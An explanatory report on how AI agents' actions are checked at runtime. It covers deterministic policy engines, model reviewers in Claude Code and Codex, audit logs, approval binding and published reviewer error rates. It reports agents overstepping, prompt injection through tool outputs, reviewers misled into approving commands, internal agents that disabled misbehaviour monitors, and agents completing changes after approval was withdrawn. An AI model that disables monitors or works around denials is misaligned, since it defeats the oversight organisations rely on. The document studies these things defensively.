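# Language-model agents as reviewers of other agents' actions, and what an audit can verify

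## Agents, execution paths and policies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as querying a database, editing a file, sending an email or running a command. The agent chooses each step as it runs, based on what it has read so far, rather than following steps a programmer fixed in advance, so two runs of the same task can take different routes. Organisations that deploy agents therefore often check a proposed action before it takes effect. The checker can be ordinary code, a person who clicks "approve", or a second language model that reads the proposal and returns a verdict such as allow or deny. The model that does the task is the acting agent, and the model that judges its proposals is the reviewer.

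Auditors must later establish from a log why each action went ahead and whether the organisation's rules allowed it. How much they can establish depends on what checked the actions, because a fixed rule in code always gives the same answer for the same input, while a language model may not.

### Harmless steps, harmful sequences

A customer service AI agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email outside the company, and neither permission is alarming by itself. If the agent reads a record and then emails its contents to an outsider, the company has leaked personal data, yet each step would pass a check of individual actions. This example appears in IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026), a news report on the Dutch security start-up Kyvvu.

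Earlier steps are only part of the context that can matter. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls against formal policies, distinguishes between whether a call is well-formed and whether it is permissible. Permissibility may depend on the state of the company's records, what the user has seen, a prior authorisation, or whether the agent already tried the same operation. For example, a refund request with every field filled in correctly may be impermissible because the order has already been refunded.

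Rules that depend on earlier actions are older than language-model agents. Consulting and accounting firms commonly maintain "Chinese walls", under which a consultant who has opened one client's files may no longer open those of the client's competitors. A static list of permissions cannot express this rule, because what it forbids depends on which files the consultant has already opened.

### The path and the policy function

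Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy built a formal framework on this observation in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (March 2026). Its central object is the execution path, the ordered record of what an agent has done on a task:

P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each step s is a triple of its type, input data and output data. The paper distinguishes three types of step by the governance problem each raises.

- A *stochastic* step is a call to a language model. Its output can vary, and it depends on everything in the model's input, including any instructions that an outsider has planted in a retrieved document.
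- A *deterministic* step is a call to a tool or external system in a defined format, such as a database query. The concern here is which data the call reads, changes or transmits. (The label describes the form of the call: the same query may well return different rows next week.)
- A *composite* step hands work to another agent, which produces a path of its own. The authors leave open how much of that second path should count in judging the first agent.

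A human approval counts as a deterministic step if it is a structured yes or no and as a stochastic step if it is free-form text, rather than having a type of its own. What matters for governance is that the approval is in the path, where later checks can look for it. Whoever builds the system decides how finely to divide a path into steps, and that choice affects what the policies can check. If a model writes a script and the agent runs it as a single step, the policies cannot check what happens inside the script.

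A policy is a function that looks at a proposed action before it runs and returns a number between 0 and 1:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The number stands for the probability that carrying out the action would violate that policy. The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, together with what the organisation has registered about it: its purpose, its owner, its risk class, and a cryptographic fingerprint of its definition. One policy needs only A. It compares the fingerprint of the running agent with the registered one and returns 1 if they differ.
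- P is the path so far. A policy on personal data can return 1 if no earlier step in P checked the data for personal information.
- s* is the proposed action. It has a type and an input but no output, since it has not happened yet.
- Σ (sigma) is a shared record that covers all of the organisation's agents and holds facts that may appear in no single agent's path, such as which agents have opened which categories of data. Kaptein and colleagues illustrate it with an information barrier of the Chinese-wall kind.

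Conventional access control is a policy that depends only on A and the type of s*, not on the path. Written instructions to the agent, such as "never send email without approval", are not policies in this sense, because they make some paths less likely but cannot block a forbidden action if the agent proposes it.

### The combined score and a worked case

An organisation will have many policies, and they may return different scores for the same action. The framework combines them into one:

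v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

For each policy, 1 − π is the chance that the action does not violate it. The product of these terms is the chance that the action violates no policy, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one violation. The multiplication is exact only if the violations are statistically independent. If two policies depend on the same fact, the calculation counts that fact twice.

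Take the customer-service agent with two fixed rules, both modelled on examples in the framework. The first concerns data leaving the company. Every data source carries a sensitivity label from 0 to 5, and an external message scores the highest label touched so far, divided by 5. The second limits the length of a task: the score rises evenly with the number of completed steps and reaches 1 at twenty. The agent has taken five steps, one of which read a customer table with label 3, and now proposes an email to an outside address. The first rule returns 3/5 = 0.6 and the second 5/20 = 0.25, so

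v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.25) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7.

Suppose the agent had instead taken five steps that touched nothing sensitive, and then proposed the same email. The first rule would return 0, and v would be 1 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25. The agent and the email are the same, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the path.

A component called the policy engine intercepts the proposed action, evaluates the policies, updates Σ, and then uses the score to pass, pause or block the action. A passed action runs. During a pause, the engine may ask a person for approval, alert someone responsible, or add a hint to the agent's context to help it find a compliant route. A block ends the task as a failure and escalates the incident. Each organisation sets its own thresholds. If the organisation in this example passes everything below 0.5 and blocks only at 0.95 or above, the first email waits for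 a person and the second goes out.

Setting thresholds involves a trade-off, because an engine that blocks every task prevents all violations but also all useful work. The framework's objective is therefore to maximise useful work while keeping expected violations, summed over all of the organisation's running agents, under a risk budget B. A budget of 0.1 means that the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. The formula for v also causes a problem as the number of policies grows. If ten policies each return a low score of 0.1, the combined score is about 0.65, which is high enough to pause the action.

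The scores also deserve less trust than their decimals suggest, because nobody has yet collected enough labelled runs to check whether a policy that returns 0.7 is right about a violation seven times in ten. The paper acknowledges that current implementations treat the outputs as grades of severity. Its reference implementation, an engine from Kyvvu, departs further from the formula. The engine's rules return only yes or no, each failed rule contributes a weight for its severity, and by default the highest weight becomes the overall score. For the middle outcome, the engine issues a warning and lets the action proceed instead of pausing it.

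### Checking before execution and checking afterwards

All of this assumes that the engine can check an action before it runs. An engine that receives the log only after the steps have finished can raise an alert, support an investigation or tighten the rules for the next task, but it cannot prevent actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. Kaptein and colleagues treat checking afterwards as a fallback, but note that some organisations have no alternative. A company that buys an agent service from a supplier may get access to the logs but no way to interrupt the agent.

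In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that existing guardrails often judge completed runs, and that checking single steps before execution remains underexplored. They trained a model to do both. On two test suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the model cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% compared with having no guard, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 points. Because the comparison is with unprotected agents, the result is good evidence for checking before execution, but it doesn't show whether a trained model does this better than a fixed rule.

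Checking runs afterwards lets an auditor test them against policies written since the runs took place, which prevention cannot do. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model convert each run once into a ledger of actions and outcomes, without reference to any particular policy. A reader then checks each new policy against the ledger alone. For eight policies, this took about a fifth of the text processing needed to reread the full runs, including the processing used to write the ledgers. The ledgers sometimes missed evidence in long tool outputs and in the contents of messages, so finding no violation in a ledger is weaker evidence of compliance than finding none in the full log.

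The engine can guarantee prevention only if no action can bypass it, so there is no guarantee if the agent can choose whether to call it. Even a well-placed engine relies on the agent staying inside the governed environment, which Kaptein and colleagues say they cannot prove for agents that run code. They also hold that where a regulator requires guarantees, all agents must stop if the engine is unavailable. Kyvvu's engine does the opposite by default in a closely related failure. If it cannot load any policies, it allows every action, and customers who want the strict behaviour have to switch it on.

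### Why the framework requires deterministic policies

Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always produce identical scores, so that auditors can check the log. Suppose the log records that the engine scored an email at 0.7 and paused it. An auditor can rerun the computation using the recorded path, the proposed action, the value of Σ at that moment and the version of the policies then in force. She should get 0.7, and if she gets 0.25 instead, she has found a fault in the log, the policy version or the engine. If the policy could return different scores from the same inputs, she could infer almost nothing from the mismatch. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that non-deterministic policies would make audit logs "unverifiable" and leave an organisation unable to state any guarantee of compliance.

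Deterministic policies also add no variation of their own, so if two runs of the same task receive different scores, the difference comes from the paths the acting agent took. *GroundEval* (2026) makes a similar argument about testing agents. Its scoring method always gives the same score to the same recorded run under the same configuration, so a change in score between two versions of a model reflects the agent's behaviour and not the evaluator's.

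The auditor can repeat a computation only if the log holds everything that went into it. A rule that confines an agent to working hours depends on the time, which is not among the four inputs, so the log needs a timestamp. Σ is harder to log because many agents update it at once, and in the reference implementation an engine may briefly work from an out-of-date copy. The auditor then needs the copy that the engine used, which may differ from what was true at the time.

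A reproducible score can still be a bad one. If someone labelled the customer table 0 by mistake, the first rule in the worked case would let the email through on every run, and the auditor's recalculation would match the log each time. Determinism lets her confirm that the engine applied the rule as written, but she must judge separately whether the rule and its labels were sensible. A fixed rule at least gives her a definite text to examine.

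The framework should be judged as a design argument. The authors call their contribution conceptual, report no experiments, and name deployment and measurement as the most immediate need. They also have a commercial interest in arguing for determinism, because they are tied to Kyvvu, which sells an engine of the kind they recommend and requires a commercial licence for production use. When the company raised €1 million in August 2026, IO+ described its product as applying fixed rules that a compliance officer can inspect, rather than relying on a second AI model's judgments.

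Two other sources offer some support for the approach of Kaptein and colleagues. *SARC* (2026), which sets out a related framework with more detail on types of constraint and on escalation, calls their work its closest contemporary and suggests that a practical version of *SARC* would use their kind of policy. Microsoft (2026) has released an open-source toolkit that also applies deterministic checks to agents at runtime. Neither source supplies the missing measurements, but the logic of the auditor's recalculation is the same whichever vendor supplies the engine.

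### A language model in place of the policy

Many organisations now let a language model do what the framework reserves for deterministic functions. In April 2026 OpenAI released a mode for its coding agent Codex in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would leave the sandbox, the closed environment where Codex normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of that month the mode accounted for most use of Codex's desktop version inside OpenAI, measured by text processed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a similar reviewer would be the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August, and named Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health among the companies already relying on it. The coding tool Cursor has also made such a reviewer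 the default for new users.

Models are attractive as reviewers because they can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the safety of a command to run a script depends on the script's contents, which Cursor's reviewer can read. Anthropic describes a reviewer that stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after the agent had failed to upload it to an internal drive. A fixed rule could also have stopped this if someone had anticipated that site or that kind of fallback.

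Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems, their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Gomes and McPeak tested theirs for what they call flapping, and give the example of a single case that the reviewer allows six times and blocks four times. In the framework's notation, π is then no longer a function, because the same inputs A, P, s* and Σ lead to more than one output. In a footnote, Kaptein and colleagues suggest recording the call to such a reviewer as another step in P. The log then shows which verdict the reviewer gave, but an auditor who runs the same model on the same input may get a different one.

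## The reviewer's call as a step in the recorded path

In their footnote, Kaptein and colleagues say that model reviewers fit easily into the framework as steps in P, but they don't develop the idea. Its implications have to be inferred from their definitions, and they might not accept every inference.

### From a proposal to a recorded verdict

Suppose an agent has completed n steps, so its path is P = (s₁, …, sₙ), and it now proposes an action s*. The engine could then proceed as follows.

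1. It holds s* and calls the reviewer, supplying the path and the proposed action.
2. The reviewer returns a verdict r, such as allow or deny.
3. The engine appends the call to the path as a stochastic step, with the material the reviewer received as its input and r as its output. The path is now P⁺ = (s₁, …, sₙ, sₙ₊₁).
4. A fixed rule looks up r in P⁺ and returns 0 for allow or 1 for deny.
5. The engine combines this score with those of the other policies, and passes, pauses or blocks s*.

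The rule in step 4 is a policy in the framework's full sense. It returns the same number whenever P⁺ and s* are the same, and an auditor can recompute that number from the log. The reviewer's call is now an event in the agent's history, like a database query, and the reviewer is no longer a policy.

Recording the reviewer's call as a step in the path doesn't change the chance that the action goes ahead. The outcome still varies between runs, but the variation is now in the recorded path rather than in the policy. If the reviewer would allow s* on six calls out of ten, about four in ten runs that reach this point with an identical P will record a deny at step n + 1, and the rule will return 1 in each of them.

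When the reviewer's call is a step in the recorded path, two runs' paths may differ only in a verdict, so the auditor cannot attribute every difference in their scores to the acting agent. The auditor can still tell whether the agent's actions also differed by leaving out the review steps and comparing the other steps up to the first point where the verdicts disagree. After that point the comparison is of little use, because an agent usually tries something else after a denial.

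Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) discuss a similar problem in regulated software development in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. They let a model's work vary freely inside a bounded region, but the result counts only if it passes an "exit check" whose conditions were fixed in advance. They note that if a second model does the approving, the exit check "itself becomes probabilistic", and they leave open when such a check can still contain the variation.

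Recording the reviewer's verdict first and then applying a fixed rule formally meets the requirement, because the reviewer is now inside the region where variation is allowed. But if the rule checks only that the verdict was "allow", acceptance varies as much as the reviewer's verdicts do. To contain that variation, the rule also needs conditions that do not depend on the verdict, such as a test result or a data label.

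Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the policy layer of its open-source toolkit, is a working example of the two-part construction. Before a policy runs, the engine collects annotations, which can include the results of classifiers and model judges. The policy, written in a rule language, then reads the annotations with the rest of the context and returns a decision. Microsoft calls the engine deterministic, meaning that the same configuration, context and "dispatcher outputs" produce the same decision. The dispatchers include the components that call the model judge, so this guarantee covers only the steps after the judge has answered.

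The Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, a more detailed description of the same engine, adds that each annotator's answer goes only into that annotator's field. A model judge therefore cannot overwrite the facts supplied by the host application. By default, the engine's telemetry omits the annotations' contents, so an auditor who has only the telemetry lacks one of the inputs the guarantee depends on.

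### Two scores for one email

A reviewer can also return a graded score instead of a yes or no, in which case the fixed rule simply passes the number on. Take an agent that has read financial data with sensitivity label 3 out of 5, and now proposes to email a report to an outside address. The fixed rule on data leaving the company returns 0.6. The reviewer puts the chance of a violation at 0.2, so

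v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

A second call to the same reviewer, on the same path and the same email, returns 0.5:

v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

If the organisation passes everything below 0.7 and blocks only at 0.95 or above, the email is sent after the first call, which scores 0.68, but held for a person to review after the second, which scores 0.8. An auditor who recalculates the scores from the two logs will get the same numbers, and both logs are correct.

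With the fixed rule at 0.6, the combined score is 0.6 + 0.4r, which reaches 0.7 when r is 0.25. Two calls therefore lead to different outcomes here only if their scores fall on opposite sides of 0.25 (or of 0.875, where blocking begins). Scores of 0.3 and 0.6 would both pause the email. These thresholds depend on the fixed rule's score. If the agent had read nothing sensitive, the rule would return 0 and both of the original calls would let the email through. If the data had carried label 4, the rule would return 0.8 and the email could not pass, whatever the reviewer's score. An organisation can therefore use fixed rules to limit the cases in which variation in the reviewer's score changes the outcome.

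Under the formula, a reviewer can also raise the combined score but never lower it. Even a reviewer that is certain the email is harmless leaves v at 0.6. If the organisation wants a favourable review to release an action that a fixed rule would otherwise stop, it has to write that into the rule, for example by having the rule return 0.2 instead of 0.6 when the path contains an allow for this email. A wrong allow then does more harm, because it cancels a warning rather than just failing to add one.

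A fixed rule can depend on a number from a model even when there is no separate reviewer. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that use tools, and illustrates it with an agent that answers support tickets. A fixed rule lets the agent send a reply if the confidence value in its request is at least 0.9, and denies the request otherwise. The acting model supplies that value. If it gives 0.91 on one run and 0.89 on the next, the customer gets an automatic reply only the first time, although the rule has not changed.

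### Reviewers with tools of their own

A reviewer that sees only the recorded path may lack the evidence it needs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge confined to the supplied text cannot check it against files, database records or other outside state, and should be able to gather such evidence before deciding. OpenAI's Codex documentation, in *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that is itself a Codex agent and can run read-only checks when context is missing, though it rarely does.

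In the framework's terms, such a review is a composite step with its own sub-path, perhaps a file read and a query followed by the verdict. The record should also include the results of those lookups, because the verdict depends on them and the file may have changed by the time an auditor opens it.

The sub-path can also affect the scores of the other policies. Kaptein and colleagues hold that when an agent delegates work, at least the highest sensitivity label reached in the sub-path should carry over to the delegating agent. Suppose the reviewer opens a label 5 file to check whether the financial email is safe. If that label carries over, the data rule's score rises from 3/5 to 5/5, v becomes 1, and the engine blocks the email because of the review.

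Whether that is the right result depends on what the reviewer returns. A bare allow or deny reveals almost nothing about the file. But after a denial, Codex passes the reviewer's rationale to the acting agent, and the rationale can include what the reviewer read. An engine could reasonably carry the label over only when the verdict comes with free text.

Reviews also count toward any limit on the length of a path. In the earlier worked case, the email came after five of a permitted twenty steps and scored 0.7. If the engine had reviewed every action, the path would contain five actions, five reviews and the review of the email. The length rule would return 11/20 = 0.55, and the combined score would be 0.82 before the reviewer's opinion was included. The agent would also reach its limit after ten actions instead of twenty.

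The simplest remedy is to count only the acting agent's steps. Jin and colleagues do nearly this. Their limit applies to rounds of the acting model's loop, and the permission decisions in the log do not count toward it. Codex has a separate limit for reviews, and interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten denials among the last fifty reviews.

### Tying a verdict to one action

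Later rules can require that a review took place. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and no human approval appears in its path, and a rule that checks for a model's verdict would work the same way. But any approval anywhere in the path satisfies such a rule as written, so an agent that obtained an allow for one email could send a different one. The rule therefore has to check for a verdict on this particular action, for example by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of s* with the verdict and comparing it with the fingerprint of the action about to run.

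A more complete version of this check comes from Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, who designed it mainly for human approvals. They point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify the item, the path or the policy version that her approval covered. In their design, a component called the commit adapter is the only one that holds the credential for the external action, and it refuses to act unless four conditions hold:

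- the path actually taken contains the required approval;
- the decision used the policy version and the records that the system fixed when the transaction began;
- the item about to be used has the same fingerprint as the approved one;
- any reused or automated decision meets the conditions set for it in advance.

The adapter can use each approval only once per transaction, and the runtime, never the model, supplies the record of the path. The first three conditions would apply unchanged to a model's verdict. The evidence is limited to tests on synthetic plans and the reconstruction of 271,035 past traces. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the design with a working approval system, so they have shown that it is feasible but not that it prevents more errors than current practice.

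The problem has already occurred in deployed products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories from three agent products, describing flaws that have all since been fixed. In twelve, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened.

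A fingerprint of the complete action addresses the twelve cases, provided it includes details such as the working directory. It does not settle the other five, because a command that runs a script stays the same when someone edits the script. For those, the engine must also fingerprint the script or recheck the relevant facts at execution. Agent frameworks differ even on the simpler problem. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by position, while OpenAI's Agents SDK uses a call identifier and a fingerprint of the arguments.

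He also tested whether acting agents would notice for themselves that an approval no longer held. In each of 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on while the agent was working. Without notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. The agents could not have discovered some of the withdrawals or changed facts, so the results are better evidence of the need for a check at execution than of the models' willingness to comply.

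A path may also contain two verdicts on the same action, so the fixed rule must specify how to treat them. In Cursor's tests, the reviewer allowed one borderline case six times in ten. If the engine calls the reviewer twice on that case and the calls are independent, a rule that requires at least one allow passes the action 84% of the time (1 − 0.4² = 0.84). A rule that requires two allows passes it 36% of the time, and a rule that uses the latest verdict passes it 60% of the time. All three rules are deterministic, and an auditor could verify any of them from the log.

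In Codex, a user can override a denial, but only for one exact action and one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the override, and the reviewer may still deny the action.

The opposite approach is to reuse an old verdict instead of asking again. Bindschaedler and colleagues permit this for human decisions if the policy version and the normalised context match and the original approver's credentials are still valid. Each reuse creates a new record that points back to the original decision. Reusing a model reviewer's verdicts this way would make repeated cases consistent, but only by making the first answer permanent. In the six-in-ten case, the organisation would in effect have a fixed rule set by a single draw.

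### What ends the regress of reviews

A review is itself a step in the path, whereas evaluating a fixed rule adds no step. If an organisation requires a reviewer to approve every step, then every review needs its own review, and the agent never completes its first action.

An extra layer of review can still be useful. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a model to score their work and a second model, the meta-judge, to check favourable scores that meet fixed trigger conditions. The meta-judge found 143 favourable scores that the evidence did not support, including some for runs that had timed out. But the meta-judge is also a model, and a third model could be used to check those 143 findings.

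In practice, fixed rules end the regress by determining which steps need review. Codex sends its reviewer only the requests that would otherwise wait for a person, and ordinary work inside the sandbox goes ahead without review. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rules that deny an action or explicitly require asking the user run before the model reviewer and still block or prompt. The reviewer is therefore never the only check on those actions.

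Mandl and colleagues would place a control wherever variation can start to affect the authoritative state of a process or the outside world. This criterion helps to justify exempting the review itself, because a reviewer with read-only tools affects either one only through its verdict, and a fixed rule already stands between the verdict and the action. If the reviewer can write files or send messages, the justification fails and its steps need checks like any other agent's.

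The regress thus ends in rules that people wrote and can inspect, though those rules may be bad. OpenAI warns that broad permissions, such as allowing every command that begins with "python", often remove the boundary that the reviewer is there to guard. Actions covered by such a permission never reach the reviewer. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a log-only mode and checking them against a representative sample of runs before letting them block anything.

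### When no verdict arrives

A reviewer can time out or return something the engine cannot parse, and the fixed rule still has to produce a result. The rule could return 1, which stops the action, only if the path contains a deny for that action, or it could return 1 unless the path contains an allow. Both versions give the same result whenever a verdict arrives. When none does, the first lets the action through and the second stops it.

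*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a deterministic policy engine for company agents in which removing a piece of evidence can never change any other outcome to "allow". An action that loses evidence it needed goes to review if no equivalent evidence remains.

Other designs also avoid treating a missing or unreadable verdict as approval. Kaptein and colleagues want timeouts to default to a block. Microsoft's engine returns a denial after any runtime error, with a reserved reason code that distinguishes it from a denial under the policy. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of model judges, asks once more when it cannot parse a verdict and then counts the case as negative. It also repeats the analysis without those cases to see whether this choice affects the results. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which proposes tests for agents written in Java, recommends marking such a case as unassessed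 and sending it for review.

Blocking the action when a verdict is missing is safe, but a block in the framework ends the whole task, so a brief network fault could throw away hours of work. Giving the missing verdict a middling score such as 0.5 is safe only in some cases. The financial email would wait for a person, because v comes to 0.8. But if the agent has touched nothing sensitive and the fixed rule returns 0, v is only 0.5 and the email goes out without review. A default score is safe in every combination only if it is at least as high as the threshold for pausing, and even then the other policies may push the total up to a block. A simpler approach is for the engine to treat a missing verdict as a separate condition that always pauses the action, unless another policy already blocks it.

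The log should record timeouts separately from denials, whatever the engine does with the action. Codex reports the two separately to the acting agent, with a message that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The distinction also affects later estimates of the reviewer's error rate. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 harmless actions, denies 20 and times out on 30. It wrongly denied about 2% of the actions it judged, but if the log recorded the timeouts as denials, its false positive rate would appear to be 5%.

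## How reviewers in use are built and how often they err

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described the reviewer in their own coding agent in enough detail to compare the two, and each has published error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which a reviewer replaces the user's approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues described Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex a month later. By November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI requires Auto-review for all Codex use inside the company, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

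### Which actions reach the reviewer

In Claude Code, fixed rules settle most actions before a model judges anything. The March design has three tiers:

1. The first tier allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with whatever the user's own permission rules allow.
2. The second allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic's reasoning is that people can inspect these edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.
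3. The third sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the machine. It also covers starting a subagent, a further agent that takes on part of the work.

While auto mode is on, it suspends broad permissions of the kind OpenAI warns about, such as permission to run any Python command, so those commands reach the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in force, though Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can allow a destructive argument that its author did not foresee. A stricter setting sends almost every shell command to the reviewer, which delays each command.

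By November, the order of checks had some exceptions. Edits to certain protected files now go to the reviewer even when the files are inside the project folder. In an optional setting called Code Mode, the reviewer judges the agent's program once before it runs, but not the tool calls the program makes. Kaptein and colleagues described the same limit for any script that an agent runs as a single step.

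Codex relies more on its sandbox, where by default the agent can read files, edit files in a designated folder and run local commands without network access. Auto-review answers the agent's requests to run a command with wider permissions, reach the network, edit files outside that folder or open a new website. Requests to control a desktop application still go to the user.

Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. They caution that the proportions depend on how an organisation configures the sandbox. An auditor of this snapshot would find a reviewer's verdict for about 7% of the actions and would have to examine the sandbox settings for the rest.

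### What the reviewer is shown

Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the outputs of its tools. Anthropic says it removes the agent's text because it might contain a persuasive but mistaken justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the step. It removes tool outputs because they are the main route for prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. A reviewer that never receives those outputs cannot be misled by them directly.

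Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. It did worse on a set of real cases of agents overstepping when it also received the agent's text and the tool outputs. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see the request.

If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot check, from its restricted view, whether the agent found the identifier in a query result or made it up. One of the current default rules addresses a similar gap by blocking a forced deletion if the command names its target only through a variable whose value does not appear in the conversation the reviewer receives. The agent can clear the block by repeating the command with the actual path written out.

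Since March, Anthropic has given the reviewer more context but still withholds tool outputs. The reviewer now also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and reports the result to the reviewer. It also checks whether an upload is going to a public or private code repository. Ordinary code supplies both facts, so the reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's account of them.

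Codex's reviewer receives considerably more information than Anthropic's. OpenAI says it sees the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, leaving out only the agent's hidden reasoning. This reviewer could often determine where "abc123" came from by reading the query result or running a read-only check of its own. It is also exposed to the agent's framing and to outside text, both of which Anthropic withholds from its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, though they do not attribute these to the fuller transcript. Anthropic tested the effect of showing a reviewer less information only on its own reviewer and test set, so its results do not show that Codex's reviewer would do better with less.

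Delegation also makes any task appear to have the user's authority, because inside a subagent the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it is still clear that the agent chose it. The reviewer then checks each of the subagent's actions and, at the end, its work as a whole. If this final check raises an objection, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

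### From evidence to a verdict

Claude Code's reviewer works from a long prompt. The fixed parts explain how to work out what an action would really do and what counts as permission from the user. Organisations can adjust the parts that set which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. The default blocks include production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository.

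Hard blocks apply whatever the user has said. A listed exception overrides a soft block, as does a user request that describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not.

These rules and their order of precedence are written as sentences that a model interprets. For blocks that must not depend on interpretation, Anthropic directs administrators to the deny rules in the permission settings. Instructions given in conversation are weaker still. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block, but it has to find the sentence in the transcript at every check, and the sentence can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

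In the March design, the reviewer decides in two stages, both using Sonnet 4.6. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of a model's output, and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, the second stage receives the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. The second stage can allow harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but it can also mistakenly allow dangerous ones, and it never checks actions that the first stage allowed.

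An action cleared at the first stage leaves no written reason in the log, because the model produces only one token. In Anthropic's test on ordinary work, the first stage cleared 91.5% of calls, so most allowed calls had no explanation. When the reviewer denies a call, the agent in most sessions now receives only the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", according to Anthropic.

At release, Codex's reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, and it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. It returns a rationale with its decision, and by default Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's machine.

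Either company can change what its reviewer blocks by rewriting the instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two internal agents had disabled systems that monitor for misbehaviour. It then gave Auto-review specific instructions to block such attempts. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying the reviewer was already expected to stop attempts to circumvent security measures. It is unclear from the statement whether the reviewer had judged those steps and allowed them, or had never received them.

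### What follows a denial

Both products let the agent continue after a first denial, whereas a block in the framework of Kaptein and colleagues ends the task. Both instruct the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the decision. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, four of the seven denials led to a safer alternative and three to a question for the user.

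Like Codex, Claude Code limits repeated denials. It goes back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. In practice, false alarms cluster. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the organisation's systems, in which case it can make the same mistake on every attempt. If false alarms were independent, they would rarely trigger these limits. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, twenty false denials would take about 5,000 reviews of harmless actions, and any given three reviews would all be false alarms about once in 16 million times.

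Anthropic has changed what the limit does in unattended runs. In March, Claude Code ended the process when it reached the limit. According to the November documentation, the action does not run but the agent keeps working. The agent can then propose more variants, each of which needs separate approval. If a reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each variant of a dangerous action, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% after three attempts and 61% after five. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a limit that stops the run gives protection that a single verdict does not.

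Users of Claude Code can open a list of recent denials and mark one to be retried. The list omits some actions that the product blocked because the reviewer's answer was missing or unreadable. An organisation that counted blocked actions from the list would therefore undercount them.

### The first published error rates

Anthropic tested its two stages in March on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
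|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is stopped only if both stages object, so the second stage's performance can be calculated from the rates for the first stage and the full process. The false positive rate is 8.5% for the first stage and 0.4% for the full process, which means the second stage upholds about 5% of the first stage's false alarms (0.4/8.5) and releases the rest. The first stage catches 93.4% of the overstepping actions, and the full process catches 83%. The second stage therefore releases about 11% of the overstepping actions that the first stage correctly flagged.

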